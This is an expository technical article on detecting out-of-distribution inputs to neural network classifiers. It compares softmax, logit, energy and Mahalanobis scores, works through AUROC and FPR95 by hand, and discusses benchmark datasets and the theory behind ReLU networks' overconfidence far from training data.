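# Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor detectors of unfamiliar inputs in neural network feature space

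## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing that an input differs in kind from a machine learning model's training data. The model is usually a classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. A classifier for ten kinds of object assigns one of the ten even to a photograph of a house number or to random pixels. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave the example of a medical diagnosis model that may keep classifying with high confidence when it should flag the case for a human. An OOD detector makes it possible to reject such an input as "none of these". Depending on the application, the system might then request human intervention, move towards a safe state, or make no prediction (Bitterwolf, Müller and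 Hein, 2023, *In or Out?*).

Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work and proposed one. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability mass lies where the training distribution has almost none. That condition is hard to check on real photographs, so in practice benchmarks use class labels instead. For an animal classifier with a "dog" class, a car is OOD, but a blurred dog is ID even if it looks very different from the training images.

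### From input to probabilities

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072. The network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. The weights start out random. Training runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts the weights a little at a time to raise the probability it assigns to the correct class.

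The activations of one layer for one input form the input's feature vector, written z = f(x) in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026). A feature vector with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space, so one can measure the distance between two inputs there. The penultimate layer, the last one before the linear map that produces the class scores, matters most for OOD detection. In common image classifiers, its feature vector has several hundred to a few thousand entries.

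The linear map has a list of weights w_c and an offset b_c for each class c. The logit, or raw score, of class c is w_c · z + b_c, which is the sum of each feature times its weight, plus the offset. Suppose a classifier has the classes cat, dog and horse, three features and no offsets. Its weights are (2, 0, 0) for cat, (0, 2, 0) for dog and (1, −1, 0) for horse. An input with the feature vector (2, 1, 0) then has the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse.

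Softmax turns logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

p_c = exp(logit_c) / Σ_j exp(logit_j)

Here the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. Because the exponential grows fast, small additions to the logits can change the probabilities substantially, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out. For example, raising the cat logit from 4 to 5 increases the probability of "cat" from 84% to 94%.

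### A score and a threshold

A detector computes one number per input, called a score, from the network's response to that input, and compares it with a threshold. Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, define the rule for a classifier with K classes. If the score S(x) is at least the threshold δ, the input keeps the classifier's label, and if it is lower, the input goes into an extra class K+1. High scores mean "familiar" under this rule, so a distance, which is large for unfamiliar inputs, is negated to make it a score.

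The threshold should be set using ID data alone. One scores a set of ID inputs and picks a value that most of them clear, typically 95%. This step requires no information about OOD inputs, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) lists as an advantage. That helps in a deployed system because nobody has a sample of every kind of unfamiliar input it will receive. With the threshold set at 95%, the detector also rejects 5% of ID inputs.

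Many scores have settings of their own, and researchers have been less strict about how they choose these. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tuned two settings of their score on 1,000 images held out from each OOD test set. They reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant. Zhang and colleagues, however, think tuning on test data leads to overoptimistic results, and they tune on separate OOD images whose classes do not occur in the test data.

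### AUROC and FPR95, worked by hand

The two most common metrics are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold varies. This area equals the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

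Take two invented detectors, each applied to the same ten ID and ten OOD inputs:

| Detector | ID scores | OOD scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 14, 13, 12, 3 | 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 2, 1 |
| B | 20, 19, 17, 15, 13, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7 | 18, 16, 14, 12, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |

AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one ID and one OOD input, in which the ID input has the higher score. Ten ID and ten OOD inputs make 100 pairs. For detector A, nine ID inputs score higher than all ten OOD inputs, which gives 90 pairs. The ID input at 3 scores higher than only the OOD inputs at 2 and 1, for a total of 92 pairs and an AUROC of 92%. For detector B, all ten ID inputs score higher than the six OOD inputs from 6 down to 1, which gives 60 pairs. Two ID inputs score higher than the OOD input at 18, three higher than the one at 16, four higher than the one at 14 and five higher than the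 one at 12. That adds 14 pairs, so the AUROC is 74%.

For FPR95, the threshold has to accept at least 95% of the ID inputs. Accepting nine of the ten would be only 90%, so it must accept all ten, which puts it at the lowest ID score. For A, that score is 3, and eight of the ten OOD inputs score higher, so FPR95 is 80%. For B, it is 7, and four OOD inputs score higher, so FPR95 is 40%.

A does much better than B on AUROC and much worse on FPR95. Its poor FPR95 comes from a single ID input, the one at 3. That input puts only eight of the hundred ID-OOD pairs in the wrong order, but it lowers the threshold past eight OOD inputs. If the threshold accepted 90% of ID inputs instead, A would let no OOD inputs through and B would still let through four. Having only ten ID inputs exaggerates the effect. The ImageNet test of Zhang and colleagues has 45,000 ID images, so the lowest 2,250 scores take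 the place of the single low score here. In both cases, AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use, while FPR95 depends on the low end of the ID scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough grading, which they called debatable, that counts an AUROC above 90% as excellent. Detector A would earn that grade while accepting most of the OOD inputs at the customary 95% threshold.

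The FPR95 above treats ID inputs as the positive class, as Liang and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. This reverses the ranking of A and B on the toy scores. To catch all ten OOD inputs, A must flag everything up to 11 and wrongly flags one ID input (10%), whereas B must flag everything up to 18 and wrongly flags eight (80%). Two papers can therefore use the name "FPR@95" for different measurements. AUROC is the same under either convention, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

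Neither number depends on how common OOD inputs are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are OOD and the threshold accepts 95% of the rest. Even a detector that catches all 100 flags 4,995 ordinary inputs, so about 2% of its alarms are correct.

### The test datasets, near and far

The same few image datasets appear in nearly every experiment. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small color photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in the same format, but 100 classes. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits from photographs of house numbers. ImageNet-1k, the standard large-scale training set, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

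The other collections serve mostly as OOD inputs. The usual test set from iNaturalist, a source of nature photographs, has 10,000 images of 110 plant species outside ImageNet-1k. Textures has 5,640 images that each show one of 47 patterns, such as stripes. Places consists of scenes, and its version for ImageNet models has 9,822 images in 50 categories of environment. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") by inspecting every image, and it has 5,879 images in 64 classes.

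An image is OOD for ImageNet-1k only if it contains none of the 1,000 classes, even in the background, and the older test sets often break this rule. A photograph in the Places category "hayfield" shows hay, which is an ImageNet class, and a "striped" image in Textures may show a zebra. In random samples of 400 images per dataset, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that 59.5% of Places was really ID, against 25.6% of Textures and 2.5% of the iNaturalist plants. These ID images inflate FPR95. If those in the Places sample score like other ID images, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of ID images would accept about 57% of the sample, and each correct acceptance would count as an error. Older ImageNet results on Places therefore deserve caution.

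Researchers sort OOD inputs by how hard they are to detect. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes in content and style, while far-OOD inputs clearly do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD because both datasets come from the same larger pool of images and show everyday objects, so little besides the class differs. SVHN is far-OOD because its digits differ from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles in meaning and low-level appearance. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes near-OOD data as having a shift in classes only and far-OOD data as also having a shift in visual domain.

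The line between near-OOD and far-OOD data is not firm. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses a measurement, the confusion log probability, instead of judgment. An ensemble of classifiers estimates how likely it is to mistake an OOD image for each ID class, and the logarithm of the average is the score for the pair of datasets. Some pairs are both near and far, depending on the class. Judging by content is even harder with ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, and Zhang and colleagues grouped its test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. They put NINCO in the near group, and iNaturalist and Textures in the far group. Near-OOD detection is therefore harder on ImageNet partly by construction. The benchmark's 2022 version did not include iNaturalist in its far group.

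OpenOOD, the benchmark behind these groupings, was created because papers used to choose their own tests. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the evaluation settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pattern in the datasets used. OpenOOD runs many detectors, about 40 in version 1.5, through one code base on fixed pairs of ID and OOD data. However, its near-OOD group for ImageNet consists of NINCO and SSB-hard, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found that 41.6% of the SSB-hard images they sampled were actually ID.

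### Output or distance

This leaves open what the score should be computed from. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) cite a 1969 definition of an outlier as a sample that appears "to deviate markedly" from the others, and they observe that it does not define deviation. Deviation can be measured on raw pixels or in a space that a network has learned, and an input can be ordinary in one and extreme in the other.

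*Nearest Neighbor Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2023) compares two detectors that use a trained classifier. One accepts an image if its maximum softmax probability, the probability of the top class, exceeds a threshold. The other takes the feature vector from the layer before the softmax classifier and rejects the image if its average distance to the k nearest training images is too large. A third option, the Mahalanobis score, also uses distances but measures them to a Gaussian fitted to each class.

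The cat, dog and horse classifier shows why the choice can matter. Its third feature has weight zero for every class, so an input with the feature vector (2, 1, 50) has exactly the same logits as (2, 1, 0), and the same 84% for "cat". If the third feature stayed near zero on all the training data, the new input lies far from that data, but no score computed from the logits can distinguish the two inputs. Real networks have a similar problem whenever the penultimate layer has more entries than there are classes, because a linear map from, say, several hundred features to ten logits has to discard some directions.

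But a distance also counts directions that have nothing to do with the classes, such as the lighting in a photograph, and a large value there may be harmless. Nor does a distance help if the network maps a strange image to (2, 1, 0). The dispute is over whether unfamiliarity is better detected from the classifier's output or from distances in feature space, and under what conditions. It remains unresolved, and in March 2026 Janiak and colleagues were still asking which properties of a feature space decide whether a Mahalanobis detector succeeds or fails.

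## Reading uncertainty from the classifier's output, and why it fails far from the training data

Scoring an input takes the least computation when the score reuses the classifier's output. The network already computes the logits to choose a label, so a score built from them needs only a few extra additions and exponentials. It also needs no stored training data, which matters when the people who run a network no longer have that data. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) gives this situation as a reason to look for methods that work without training statistics.

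One argument for measuring uncertainty from the logits is that they contain everything the classifier uses to choose a label. If unusual lighting increases an input's feature-space distance from the training data but leaves the logits unchanged, a score based on the logits does not flag the input needlessly.

### Three scores computed from the logits

The first score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the softmax probabilities p_c:

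MSP(x) = max_c p_c

When Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the classifier's top probability as a baseline in 2016, they warned that it is a poor measure of confidence by itself. Their classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, gave random noise a top probability of 91% on average. Real digits usually scored even higher, and the AUROC for separating them from the noise was 90%. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against photographs of scenes, the AUROC was 95%. The same score also separated the CIFAR-10 classifier's correct answers from its mistakes with an AUROC of 93%, so a single threshold gives some protection against both unfamiliar inputs and misclassifications.

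Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, skipped the softmax and used the top logit itself:

MaxLogit(x) = max_c logit_c

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) can be low for a familiar input when a classifier has many similar classes. Suppose a photograph of a dog gives logits of 10 and 10 for two similar breeds and 0 for a third class, while an unfamiliar image gives 3, 0 and 0. The MSP is 50% for the dog and 91% for the unfamiliar image, so the unfamiliar image wrongly looks more familiar. The maximum logits, 10 and 3, put the two in the right order. On CIFAR-10, where few classes resemble each other, replacing the MSP with the maximum logit raised the average AUROC by only 0.14 points. With a classifier for 365 kinds of scene, it raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%, but much of that gain came from artificial images.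 The AUROC rose from 72% to 98% on computer-generated blobs, but only from 61% to 64% on photographs of scenes outside the training classes.

The third score is the energy, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, took from physics-inspired models that assign each input a single number:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(logit_j)

Low energy indicates a familiar input, so the familiarity score is −E. Because the largest exponential dominates the sum, −E is usually close to the maximum logit. For the cat, dog and horse logits 4, 2 and 1, −E is 4.17.

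The three scores are related by log MSP = MaxLogit + E. In the example, 4 − 4.17 = −0.17, and exp(−0.17) gives back the 84% for "cat". The maximum logit tends to be higher for ID inputs and the energy tends to be lower, so adding them cancels part of the signal. Liu and colleagues illustrated this with a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN house number. Their MSPs were 1.0 and 0.99, while their −E values were 11.19 and 7.11. Replacing MSP with energy lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on SVHN and Textures, so most of the gain was at the customary threshold and not in the overall ranking.

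### Why magnifying an input drives confidence to 1

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that MSP is certain to fail on some inputs when the network uses ReLU (*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, 2018). ReLU is the function that replaces negative values with zero.

For any given input, each ReLU unit is either on (it passes its value along) or off (it outputs zero). As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only computes weighted sums of weighted sums, and these collapse into one affine map, meaning a linear map plus an offset:

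logits = Vx + b

Here V has a row of weights v_c and b has an offset b_c for each class c. There are finitely many on-off patterns, so they divide the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own V and b. The regions are convex polytopes, which have flat sides.

The theorem applies when V has no two identical rows in any region. In that case, for almost every input x, the softmax probability of some class at the scaled input ax approaches 1 as a goes to infinity.

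The proof begins with the path of the point ax, which is a straight line away from the origin. A convex region contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the line cannot leave a region and come back later. Since the number of regions is finite, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that region the logit of class c is a(v_c · x) + b_c, and the gap between classes k and l is

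a(v_k − v_l) · x + (b_k − b_l)

Let k be the class with the largest v_k · x. The gap between its logit and each other class's logit grows in proportion to a, apart from a fixed offset. The probability of class k is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap)), with one term for each other class, so it goes to 1 as the gaps grow.

"Almost every x" excludes inputs for which two classes tie for the largest v_c · x. If the rows differ, a random x has probability zero of producing such a tie. Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine a normally trained network violating the condition on the rows, and they knew of no way to force a violation during training.

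If two classes have logits 2a and a, the confidence in the first is 1 / (1 + exp(−a)), which is 0.731 at a = 1 and 0.99995 at a = 10. The theorem describes only the limit, and confidence can fall before reaching it. With logits 2a and a + 5, the second class leads with confidence 0.98 at a = 1, the two classes tie at a = 5, and the first class reaches 0.99995 at a = 15. A detector might therefore flag a moderately magnified input and accept a more strongly magnified one.

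Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, doesn't help. With a temperature of 1,000, the first example still reaches 0.99995, but at a = 10,000 instead of 10. Adding a "none of these" output doesn't solve the problem either, because another logit may grow faster than the new one.

Radial basis function networks don't have this problem. Their logits are weighted sums of terms exp(−γ · distance²), with one term for each training point. Far from all the training points, every term is near zero, so the logits are nearly equal and so are the probabilities. Hein and colleagues contrasted these networks with ReLU networks and derived a distance beyond which the probabilities are guaranteed to be nearly equal. For ten classes, γ = 1 and a total weight difference between classes of at most 100, an input at distance 2.7 or more from every training point gets a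 probability between 9% and 11% for each class.

One reply keeps the ReLU network and changes how it makes predictions. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the overconfidence mainly to using a single best estimate of the weights, and proposes averaging the softmax output over a distribution of plausible weights instead. Far from the data, different weight settings can favor different classes, in which case the average is less extreme than any one of them. However, a standard trained network doesn't provide this distribution, so the method gives up some of the simplicity that made output scores attractive.

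### Energy in the same limit

Hein and colleagues concluded that techniques operating on the classifier's output cannot identify these inputs as OOD. This was written before the energy score, and it is too strong for scores that depend on the level of the logits and not only on the gaps. Far along the line, both the maximum logit and −E are approximately a times the largest v_c · x. Whether they rise or fall depends on the sign of that number, which the theorem leaves open. Two pairs of logits show the difference:

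| Logits | Factor a | MSP | Maximum logit | −E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a and a | 1 | 0.731 | 2 | 2.31 |
| 2a and a | 10 | 0.99995 | 20 | 20.00 |
| −a and −2a | 1 | 0.731 | −1 | −0.69 |
| −a and −2a | 10 | 0.99995 | −10 | −10.00 |

MSP doesn't distinguish the two cases. Energy scores the first input as increasingly familiar and the second as increasingly unfamiliar, so it can work in the limit but isn't guaranteed to. Magnified training images are probably a bad case for energy, because their top logit usually starts out positive, and magnifying the image also magnifies the logits if the network's offsets are small. By contrast, a distance in feature space grows without bound whenever the features do.

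### Photographs are not magnified inputs

Hein and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixels have a fixed range and an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. They then scaled up random noise. The median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 8.1 for their CIFAR-10 classifier and 28.1 for their SVHN classifier. Most of the results were no longer valid images. But even after they projected the magnified noise back into the valid range, each of their four classifiers assigned more than 95% confidence to over 98% of it.

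They also retrained the networks to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to maximize that confidence. For CIFAR-10, the median factor rose to 45.3 and the share of overconfident answers on projected noise fell to 3.4%. For SVHN, that share only fell to about half. The theorem still holds for the retrained networks, so retraining moved the regions of high confidence further away but did not remove them.

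Ordinary unfamiliar photographs are less of a problem. The same normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier had an average top probability of 94.9% on its own test images, 80.0% on SVHN and 76.4% on CIFAR-100. An average of 80% is far too high for house numbers, since the classifier's classes are all animals and vehicles, but it is lower than 94.9%, and MSP got an AUROC of 85% on SVHN.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) examined this gap between theory and practice in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. Across datasets and architectures, the AUROC of softmax confidence ranged from 75% to 99%, whereas it would be near 50% if softmax confidence were as uninformative as its critics say. Methods designed to capture uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 points. Pearce and colleagues think diagrams with two input dimensions have misled people, because the obvious way to make an outlier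 in two dimensions is to move a point further out, which magnifies the input. Magnifying an image makes its pixels brighter, and it isn't clear that a brighter digit should count as OOD.

They instead picture a deep network as a filter. Training on a set of classes teaches the network to respond to the features that distinguish those classes. An unrelated image mostly lacks these features, or has them in odd combinations, so its activations are weaker and less familiar and its logits are closer together. To test this, they trained a network on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, then fed it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns that the network classified with the highest confidence were noisy, but all had features resembling those of digits.

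In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a similar tendency on eight datasets of images and text. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a small model to tell it apart from the training data. The better this model did, the closer the original network's predictions came to a constant, roughly the one that minimizes the training loss when the input is ignored. For a classifier, this constant is the frequency of each class in the training data, such as 10% each for ten balanced classes, so the trend is the opposite of the one in the theorem.

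The two results are compatible because they concern different ways of leaving the training data. Magnifying an input magnifies its feature vector, while the rotated, noisy and restyled inputs of Kang and colleagues produced weaker signals in the later layers. When the signal is weak, the network's fixed offsets determine most of the output, which is then close to the constant. Kang and colleagues reported exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to fool the network, and did not claim to know exactly when the effect is reliable.

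It is also a tendency across whole datasets, so it can fail for individual inputs. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, a set of rotated digits, the average prediction drifts towards the constant. Yet *Epistemic Deep Learning*, a thesis from 2025, shows an ordinary network that gives a rotated 8 the wrong label with 99.95% confidence. A detector based on MSP would accept that image at almost any threshold.

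Finally, the proof requires finitely many affine regions, which smooth alternatives to ReLU, such as GELU (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), don't produce. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) repeats the explanation that the outermost regions are unbounded and the affine map on each continues without end, but cautions that results about how ReLU networks extrapolate are often overstated. I therefore take the theorem as showing that high softmax confidence doesn't guarantee that an input is familiar, not as a prediction about typical OOD images.

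### Softmax discards how common a feature vector is

MSP has a second weakness, which occurs even without magnification. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which describe how the classes compare with each other. Suppose two classes are equally common, and a feature vector has a probability density of 10⁻³ among cats and 10⁻⁴ among dogs. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "cat" is 10/11, or 91%. For a vector with densities of 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻³¹, the probability is also 91%, even though this vector is 10²⁷ times rarer. A classifier that had learned the exact class probabilities would output 91% for both, so better training on the same labels can't fix this.

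In the cat, dog and horse classifier, the third feature had no effect on the logits. With 512 features and ten classes, at least 502 independent directions in feature space have no effect on the logits. Moving along at least one more direction can only add the same amount to every logit, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but shifts the energy and the maximum logit. The features of unfamiliar inputs seem to move in such directions. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Kang and colleagues, the share of a feature vector that lay within the main directions used by the next layer fell as the inputs became more distorted.

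Pearce and colleagues explain that, at the usual 95% threshold, softmax confidence flags a point only if it lies closer to a class boundary than 95% of the training data does, whereas a density estimate flags any point outside the training clusters. Ambiguous training images shrink the area softmax confidence can flag even further, because they legitimately lie near the boundaries.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy repairs this, since it is "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". Their argument treats exp(−E) as an unnormalized density, but training with labels doesn't enforce that, because the standard classification loss uses only the softmax probabilities. Adding 100 to every logit of one input would lower its energy by 100 and leave its loss unchanged. In the gradient they derive, the loss pushes the correct logit up by 1 − p, where p is its probability,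 and pushes the others down by a total of 1 − p, so it doesn't favor any overall logit level.

This suggests that energy works mainly because familiar inputs have a top logit that stands out. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) supports that interpretation. The mean logit was often similar for ID and OOD inputs, but the OOD logits were flatter, with a lower maximum and higher values for the other classes. The paper proposes a score called LogitGap, the average gap between the top logit and all the others. Like MSP, LogitGap doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit, so it can't measure density either. Training a model to estimate density directly doesn't easily solve this. Elflein (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, found that plain energy-based models trained this way had no inherent advantage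 over other density estimators on most datasets.

Pearce and colleagues estimated how much OOD detection suffers when a score ignores the density of the training features. They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet18, on each of five small datasets and used the other four as OOD data. The entropy of the softmax probabilities had an average AUROC of 88.4%, while a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the same networks' feature vectors had 92.6%. They attributed the 4.2-point difference to inputs that lie outside the training clusters but still get high confidence, and the remaining 7.4 points below a perfect score to overlap, where an OOD input has a feature vector like those of training images.

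The balance varied a lot between datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, high confidence outside the clusters accounted for a loss of 9.7 points and overlap for 1.5. On CIFAR-100 the losses were 2.0 and 17.5. The split also depends on how well the Gaussian mixture estimates the density, because any error in it counts as overlap. Pearce and colleagues put considerable effort into tuning the mixture, but a better density estimate could still show that some of the 7.4 points attributed to overlap came from high confidence outside the clusters.

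## Fitting a Gaussian to each class: the Mahalanobis detector

Fitting a probability density to the training features is one way to recover what softmax discards. Lee, Lee and colleagues did this with one Gaussian per class in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). A Gaussian in many dimensions is a cloud of points that is densest at its mean and thins out faster in some directions than in others. The score is the distance from an input's feature vector to the nearest cloud, measured relative to the cloud's shape. This is a post-hoc detector, meaning that it works on an already trained classifier without changing it.

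### Class means, one covariance matrix and a threshold

Fitting the Gaussians takes one pass through the N training images. Let z_i be the penultimate feature vector of image i and N_c the number of images in class c. The class mean is the average

μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ_i z_i, over the images i in class c

A covariance matrix describes the shape of a cloud. For d features it is a d × d table with each feature's variance on the diagonal. The other entries show how strongly each pair of features rises and falls together. Lee and colleagues use a tied covariance, meaning one matrix C for all classes. They subtract from each feature vector the mean of its own class, written μ_c(i), and average over the whole training set:

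C = (1/N) Σ_i (z_i − μ_c(i)) (z_i − μ_c(i))ᵀ

For a new input with feature vector z, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is

MD_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis score is the smallest of these distances over all classes. The detector rejects the input if the score exceeds the usual 95% threshold.

Lee and colleagues tested the score on a 34-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD data. The FPR95 was 67.5% for MSP and 45.5% for the Mahalanobis score, and the AUROC rose from 89.9% to 93.9%. The tuned softmax score of Liang and colleagues did much better, with an FPR95 of 13.5%. Lee and colleagues then made two additions to their method, slightly perturbing each input and combining scores from several layers. Either one was enough to beat the tuned softmax score, and using both brought the FPR95 down to 3.6%. They tuned these additions on 1,000 images from each pair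 of ID and OOD datasets, or on adversarial images. The paper's best-known results use these additions as well as the Gaussian fit to the penultimate layer.

### How Gaussian classes lead to softmax

Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian model with a result from classical statistics. Suppose the feature vectors of each class really do follow a Gaussian with mean μ_c and the tied covariance C. The density of class c at z is then a constant times exp(−½ MD_c(z)), and the constant is the same for every class. If class c makes up a share π_c of the data, Bayes' rule gives

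P(c | z) = π_c exp(−½ MD_c(z)) / Σ_j π_j exp(−½ MD_j(z))

Multiplying out the distance splits the exponent into three terms:

−½ MD_c(z) = −½ zᵀC⁻¹z + μ_cᵀC⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀC⁻¹μ_c

The term −½ zᵀC⁻¹z doesn't depend on the class, so it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. What remains is exactly a softmax over the logits w_c · z + b_c, with

w_c = C⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀC⁻¹μ_c + log π_c

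The logits are linear in z because the covariance is tied across classes. If each class had its own matrix, the quadratic terms would differ between classes and would not cancel.

Softmax drops the cancelled term, which OOD detection needs because it grows as z moves away from the origin in any direction. The energy score doesn't reliably restore it. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, point out that a network with these weights and offsets gives the same class probabilities as the best possible classifier, yet its energy does not follow the density. By the expansion above, −E equals the log density plus ½ zᵀC⁻¹z, up to a constant, so the energy score makes feature vectors far from the origin look more familiar than they are.

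The converse of the derivation fails, because a softmax posterior does not imply Gaussian classes. *cs229 notes2*, a set of notes from a Stanford machine learning course, states this for two classes. For example, if two equally common classes are Gaussian in a single feature z, with means 1 and −1 and variance 1, the probability of the first class given z is 1 / (1 + exp(−2z)). If z is instead uniform between −3 and 3, and each point's label is drawn with that same probability, the density of the first class becomes 1 / (3 + 3 exp(−2z)) on this interval. This density rises, levels off and drops abruptly to zero at 3, so the class is not Gaussian, but the best classifier is the same as before.

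The same construction works with any overall distribution of z. The training loss uses only the predicted probabilities, so a low loss cannot show that the features are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues accordingly wrote only that the features "might also follow" such a distribution. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, the Gaussian model is better if its assumptions hold, but logistic regression, the two-class version of softmax, is more robust if they don't.

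As further support, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, ignoring the network's softmax layer. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, this matched the softmax layer's accuracy of 93.7%, 78.3% and 96.7%, respectively. They found this surprising because Gaussian classifiers trained from scratch usually do much worse than softmax.

However, the experiment doesn't test the distances themselves, which matter most for OOD detection. The choice of the nearest class depends only on differences between distances, and zᵀC⁻¹z cancels from those differences too. Matching accuracy shows that the fitted means and covariance put the class boundaries in about the right places, but it is only weak evidence that the distances are right for inputs far from all classes.

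### The distance as a sum over directions

The inverse matrix C⁻¹ is easier to understand in a different coordinate system. Every covariance matrix has d perpendicular directions u_1, …, u_d, its eigenvectors, along which the data are uncorrelated. The variances along them are the eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_d. Janiak and colleagues write the distance in these coordinates as

MD_c(z) = Σ_i (u_i · (z − μ_c))² / λ_i

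Each term is the squared number of standard deviations between the input and the class mean along one direction. Suppose there are two directions, with variances 4 and 0.25, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. A point two units from the mean along the first direction is one standard deviation out, which is quite ordinary, and its squared Mahalanobis distance is 2² / 4 = 1. A point two units from the mean along the second is four standard deviations out, and its squared Mahalanobis distance is 2² / 0.25 = 16. The Euclidean distance is 2 for both points.

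The directions need not line up with single features. Suppose two features each have variance 2.125 and usually rise and fall together, with a covariance of 1.875. Then the variance is 4 along the direction (1, 1) and 0.25 along (1, −1). A point 1.41 above the mean on both features again has a squared distance of 1, while a point 1.41 above on one and 1.41 below on the other has a squared distance of 16. The second point is less than one standard deviation from the mean on each feature, so only the combination is unusual. A detector that treated the features separately would give both points the same squared distance of 1.88.

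Dividing by the variance gives the most weight to directions in which the training data barely vary. Whether this helps detection depends on how far unfamiliar inputs lie from the class means in those directions, which the formula does not determine.

### Familiar inputs do not sit at distance zero

In a high-dimensional feature space, hardly any ID input is close to its class mean. If the Gaussian model holds, each term in the sum above is the square of a standard normal variable, with mean 1 and variance 2. The d terms are independent, so the squared distance from an ID input to its own class mean has a chi-squared distribution with mean d and standard deviation √(2d). With 2,048 features, the mean is 2,048 and the standard deviation is 64. Practically all ID inputs have squared distances between about 1,800 and 2,300, and a threshold of about 2,154 accepts 95% of them.

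*A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets thresholds directly from the chi-squared distribution, for agents that learn by trial and error. This requires the features to be close to Gaussian, whereas setting the threshold on held-out ID inputs does not.

Small shifts are hard to detect when the baseline distance is large. If OOD inputs follow a Gaussian with the same covariance as the class and a mean at Mahalanobis distance δ from the class mean, their squared distances average d + δ², where d is the number of features. With 2,048 features, a shift of δ = 8 adds 64 to the average, which is one standard deviation of the ID squared distances, and the AUROC is about 76%. With ten features, the same shift raises the average from 10 to 74, while the ID standard deviation is only 4.5, so detection is almost perfect.

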